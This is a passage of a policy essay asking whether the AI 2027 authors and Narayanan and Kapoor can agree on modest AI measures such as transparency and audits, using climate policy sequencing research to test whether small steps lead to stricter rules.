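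The two groups disagree enormously about the long term. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, expect AI to transform the world radically within a decade, perhaps through superintelligence. They think progress will accelerate sharply once AI systems automate AI research. When the article was written, their median dates for "strong AGI" were 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2033 for Larsen and 2035 for Lifland. Strong AGI means systems that can do virtually everything people can do, just as well but faster and more cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual change, as with electricity or the internet. They think strong AGI would have to develop through long experience in the real world, which would limit how quickly it could arrive, and that people will outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years.

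The article lists eleven points of agreement, and the first five are predictions or descriptions. The authors agree that AI will be a normal technology before strong AGI arrives, and that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived within the next decade. They think AI systems may soon match experts on most existing benchmarks but still fail at some everyday tasks, such as booking a flight. They also expect AI to matter at least as much as the internet and think strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029, though the *AI 2027* team only narrowly agrees with the 2029 prediction.

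The other six points concern risks and policy:

| Point of agreement | What it asks for | Remaining difference or qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment, or training AI to act on human values, is unsolved | More research, and other safeguards in case it fails | *AI 2027* authors expect those safeguards to fail against superhuman AI |
| AI must not control critical systems | No autonomous control of, for example, nuclear weapons or data centres | *AI 2027* authors might allow it later, after rigorous proof of safety |
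| Transparency and auditing are beneficial | Required disclosure, independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers | None stated |
| Governments need to understand AI | Technical staff, and a role in evaluating models | None stated |
| The spread of AI is generally good | Government help with adoption | Neither side wants to push AI into everything as fast as possible |
| Secret, rapid self-improvement would be dangerous | Government vigilance and more public information | Whether automated AI research would produce rapid gains at all |

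Only the points on auditing and government expertise come close to measures a legislature could adopt. The others give a direction without specifying who should do what. Even so, the Asterisk article makes a strong claim for the list as a whole, describing many actions as "sensible in any possible future world".

This is better evidence for the consensus reading than most no-regret lists provide. Winter and Bullock argued that optimists and pessimists *should* agree on a programme, but here people with opposed forecasts actually did. Their proposals are not entirely timid, either. They want auditors to evaluate the safety of AI systems during and at the end of training, which is more than the compliance audits Illinois later required.

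The article does not say what should happen if an auditor finds a dangerous system. It gives no budget for government expertise and no threshold at which a developer must submit to an audit. It also leaves out export controls, licences, limits on open models, powers to block a release, and a pause in development. The two sides would probably disagree on several of these, since Narayanan and Kapoor favour open models and oppose policies that restrict AI to a few companies. The list is therefore not a reliable ranking of what matters most to either side.

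The agreement also holds only until a point that its members may be unable to recognise. Both sides agree that AI is normal until strong AGI, but the *AI 2027* side thinks it could stop being normal somewhat earlier, and would then want far more than transparency. Narayanan and Kapoor have argued elsewhere that people may not know whether they have built AGI even after the fact. One side could therefore decide that the agreement had ended while the other saw no reason to change anything, which is the brittleness Stix and Maas feared.

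### Why there is no easy middle position

Before the joint article appeared, Narayanan and Kapoor explained in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, why attempts to find a position between theirs and *AI 2027* tend to fail. They consider each view a coherent account of how technology changes society, so someone who takes half of each may end up with an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge". They add that if their view is wrong, it is more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong.

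The two groups also disagree about which questions matter. *AI 2027* treats AI that improves itself as central. Narayanan and Kapoor barely discuss it, because they think the main limits on AI's power lie outside the technology and that a better design would not remove those limits. When the other group asks them to describe 2035 or 2045, they answer that such scenarios are meaningful only within that group's view. This makes it hard for the groups to test stronger measures together. The AI Futures Project's scenario scrutiny, for example, relies on a kind of forecasting that Narayanan and Kapoor reject.

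New AI models may not settle the dispute either. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI's effects will be slow even if capabilities advance quickly, so they warned readers who were disappointed by GPT-5 in 2025 against taking it as support for this view. For the same reason, they do not think an impressive new model should count against it. Waiting for a few more model releases would probably not bring agreement, which is a good reason to work on policy first.

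They draw that conclusion themselves, and write that common ground in policy matters more than agreement in beliefs. But they expect even the relatively easy measures to be a huge challenge, and see little hope for radical ones if the easy ones fail. Success with easy measures would therefore be a sign that harder ones are possible, and perhaps a precondition for them, but this doesn't mean that easy measures cause harder ones.

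RAND instead looks for agreement on prerequisites. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue that humanity needs two things to benefit from AI. One is an "ecosystem" in which people live alongside AI and keep meaningful control over their lives. The other is a global security architecture that keeps rivals stable enough to build that ecosystem. They hope this approach will turn polarised debates into work on concrete strategies.

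Prerequisites can attract a wider coalition than measures can. Yuan (2026), in a note also titled *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, introduces a Chinese version of the report and highlights its claim that the United States and China both want to avoid losing the capacity for self-determination. Few governments would reject that aim, but an American official could conclude that it requires tighter export controls on chips, while a Chinese official could conclude that it requires removing them. In Sunstein's terms, this is agreement on an abstraction, which becomes useful for policy only when somebody ties it to a specific practice. The joint article has narrower appeal, but anyone can check whether a government has hired technical staff or a company has admitted an auditor.

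### Do small steps lead to larger ones?

Researchers on climate policy have studied how weak policies might prepare the way for strong ones. They call this *policy sequencing*. Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues (2017), in *What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way*, set out a model of it, and they published a journal version as *Sequencing to Ratchet Up Climate Policy Stringency* (2018). Economists generally prefer a carbon price that rises over time, but governments rarely manage to introduce a high one at the start. Pahle and colleagues name four barriers:

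- the policy costs too much;
- powerful groups benefit from the status quo;
- government lacks the necessary institutions, or people do not trust them;
- other jurisdictions can take a free ride on the effort.

In their model, a government first adopts a policy that these barriers allow. That policy then weakens at least one barrier, for example by making clean technology cheaper, so the government can adopt a stricter policy. This continues until another barrier stops it. They call the process "ratcheting up" when a policy becomes stricter and "ratcheting out" when it spreads to new industries or places.

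For coalitions, the most relevant effect of an early policy is that it changes who has political power. A subsidy for solar panels, for example, helps solar companies grow. These companies stand to profit from stronger climate policy, so they lobby for it, which helps them grow further. Legal Planet's *Step-by-Step* (2024) credits the political scientist Nina Kelsey with naming this cycle the "green spiral."

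Pahle and colleagues illustrate the model with Germany and California. The German government that took office in 1998 planned to expand renewable energy, but the economics ministry was responsible for renewable energy policy and could obstruct the plans. In 2002 the environment minister had that responsibility transferred to his own ministry, which could then build expertise. Germany also helped persuade the European Union to adopt targets for 2020, and in 2011 it adopted very ambitious national targets for 2050. California has a special right to ask the federal government for permission to set stricter vehicle emission standards, which other states may then copy. It has used this right repeatedly, and federal standards have become stricter in response.

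Meckling, Sterner and Wagner (2017), in *Policy Sequencing toward Decarbonization*, find a similar order in California and the European Union, where support for clean technology mostly came before carbon pricing. This support built up interest groups and lowered costs. But they warn that companies can make excessive profits from it, and that governments can become locked into expensive policies.

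An early coalition may even block the next step. Pahle and colleagues report anecdotal evidence that Germany's renewable energy companies became a significant force against replacing their subsidies with stricter carbon pricing, because the change threatened their business. The policy had created a lobby for renewable energy subsidies, not necessarily for the best climate policy.

A weak measure may also have had another purpose from the start. *Sequencing, spending, and symbolism* (Lilliestam, 2025) examined low carbon taxes and found that they mainly served aims such as raising money for the general budget. Some governments did start low to avoid opposition, planning to raise the tax later. The existence of a carbon tax therefore doesn't show whether the government planned to raise it.

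Even a successful sequence may not make the hard step much smaller. In *Modelling the impacts of policy sequencing on energy decarbonization*, Luo, Peng and colleagues simulated American policies that begin with large subsidies and later turn to penalties, and found that the government would still need penalties of a similar size. If this carried over to AI, legislators would face much the same fight over compulsory rules even after years of funding for evaluation.

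### The problem with choosing successes

Germany and California are poor tests of whether sequencing usually works, because Pahle and colleagues chose them as two of the world's most advanced jurisdictions in climate policy. They would not have chosen a place that took a small step and then stopped.

Suppose 50 countries want to cut emissions, and 40 of them begin with subsidies. Eight of those 40 later adopt a strong carbon price, as do two of the other ten. That is 20% of each group, so the subsidies made no difference. But someone who studies only the ten countries with a strong carbon price will find that 80% of them began with subsidies, and may conclude that subsidies lead to carbon prices.

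A larger study only partly solves this problem. Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff (2022), in *Policy sequencing towards carbon pricing among the world's largest emitters*, observed that sequencing had become an influential idea "without much evidence" beyond individual cases. They studied the G20 economies and 18 other large emitters and found consistent sequences leading towards carbon pricing. However, the working-paper version, *Policy Sequencing Towards Carbon Pricing* (2022), describes its evidence as coming from major emitters that eventually introduced a national carbon price. Such evidence can show that carbon pricing tends to come late, but not how often earlier policies fail to lead to it or whether they caused the later ones.

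Pahle and colleagues say that anyone claiming sequencing has to identify a barrier, explain how the earlier policy helped overcome it, and show that a stricter policy followed as a result. They admit that this is very hard to do rigorously. They also discuss whether a government might jump directly from one path to another, though the political scientist they cite on this thinks such jumps are rare.

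### From transparency laws to audit laws

American AI laws appear to follow the expected order. Less than a year after California adopted its transparency law, SB 53, Illinois adopted a similar one that added audits. The policy seems to have spread to another state and become stricter at the same time.

The veto of SB 1047 had shown that the barrier existed, and transparency laws could plausibly have lowered it. An auditor can check whether a company follows its safety framework only if the company has one, and SB 53 had already required large developers to publish one. An audit in Illinois therefore added less cost than it would have if companies had to start from nothing.

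The last part of the test is the hardest to meet, because the alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model came after California's law and before Illinois's. If that alarm was the main reason audits became acceptable, Illinois might have passed the same law without California's example, and the episode would be closer to a jump than to a ratchet. Nobody can say how much each contributed from a single sequence of events.

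It is also doubtful that one coalition was behind both laws. Anthropic supported the California bill and influenced the Illinois one, but a company can ask for amendments without driving a bill. Illinois also had different legislators, who had other groups to satisfy. One company's involvement in both states is weak evidence that a coalition formed around transparency and then moved on to audits.

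The laws also haven't yet created a group like the solar companies. Firms that audit AI could become one, because they would earn money from stricter requirements and so have a reason to lobby for them. But the first audits in Illinois are not due until 2028. Once these firms exist, they might also act like Germany's renewable energy companies by defending the annual paperwork check they are paid for against a government test that would replace it.

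California's vehicle rules helped to raise national standards, but the federal government may also push standards down. Anthropic's draft federal AI bill would override state rules on outside audits in favour of a federal system. If that system were weaker than what the states would have adopted, early supporters of modest state laws would have helped to stop standards from rising. If it were stronger, the state laws would have been a useful first stage. The outcome will be better evidence about sequencing than the order in which California and Illinois acted.

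### Who is in the coalition, and what happens when it has to pay?

The joint article brings together people who disagree sharply about the future, but they do not represent everyone with a stake in AI policy. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity, and they remark that only in Silicon Valley could people regard this view as sceptical. The agreement does not include people who think AI is mostly hype, the AI companies that would have to admit auditors, or the residents who oppose data centres near their homes. Many of those residents would probably reject the claim that the spread of AI is generally good.

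An agreement that leaves people out is easier to reach but harder to turn into law. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, recommends winning over governments that have lost interest in AI safety with measures that reduce risks from AI and also serve another goal the government already has. For example, using AI to develop vaccines could appeal to ministers who want economic growth while helping to protect people from pathogens designed with AI. Government evaluation of AI could also help officials follow trends in technology and improve national security.

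She insists that the other benefit must be genuine, and warns against promoting safety measures under false pretences. That would be dishonest and a poor way to build a lasting coalition. A minister who supported an evaluation centre as a service to industry may feel deceived when its founders ask for power to block a product. If the founders had explained from the start that the centre might one day support stricter rules, fewer ministers might have joined, but those who did would be less likely to leave.

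A coalition can also weaken when its members have to spend money. Both sides of the joint article want more technical expertise in government, but Congress has given the American testing centre far less money than its supporters in both parties wanted. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's warning that even the easy measures would be difficult.

A low-cost measure could also reduce support for a stronger one, as happened in some of the nudge experiments. The coalition defence relies on the opposite effect, and nobody has yet measured which effect is stronger in AI policy.

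Timing is another problem for the defence. Germany took 13 years to go from its 1998 plans to its 2011 targets. At that pace, AI policy that began in 2025 would reach the equivalent point in 2038, after all three of the *AI 2027* authors' median dates for strong AGI. State legislatures have moved faster than that, but people who expect short timelines still have less reason than those who expect long ones to accept a small step now in return for a larger one later.

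One response is to agree on the later step in advance. Whittlestone suggests drafting regulation that is not politically possible today, so that it is ready if an incident or a startling new capability revives governments' interest. People with opposed forecasts could go further and decide now what evidence would lead them to support such regulation. Both sides in the joint article have said they are working together on measurements that would distinguish between the futures they predict, and Narayanan and Kapoor plan to develop their own tests of AI agents into an early warning system.

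But the two sides may want different kinds of evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor think new capabilities are necessary for AI to transform society but not always sufficient, so they might wait for effects in the wider economy. For someone who expects a company to automate AI research in secret, those effects could come too late to be a useful warning.
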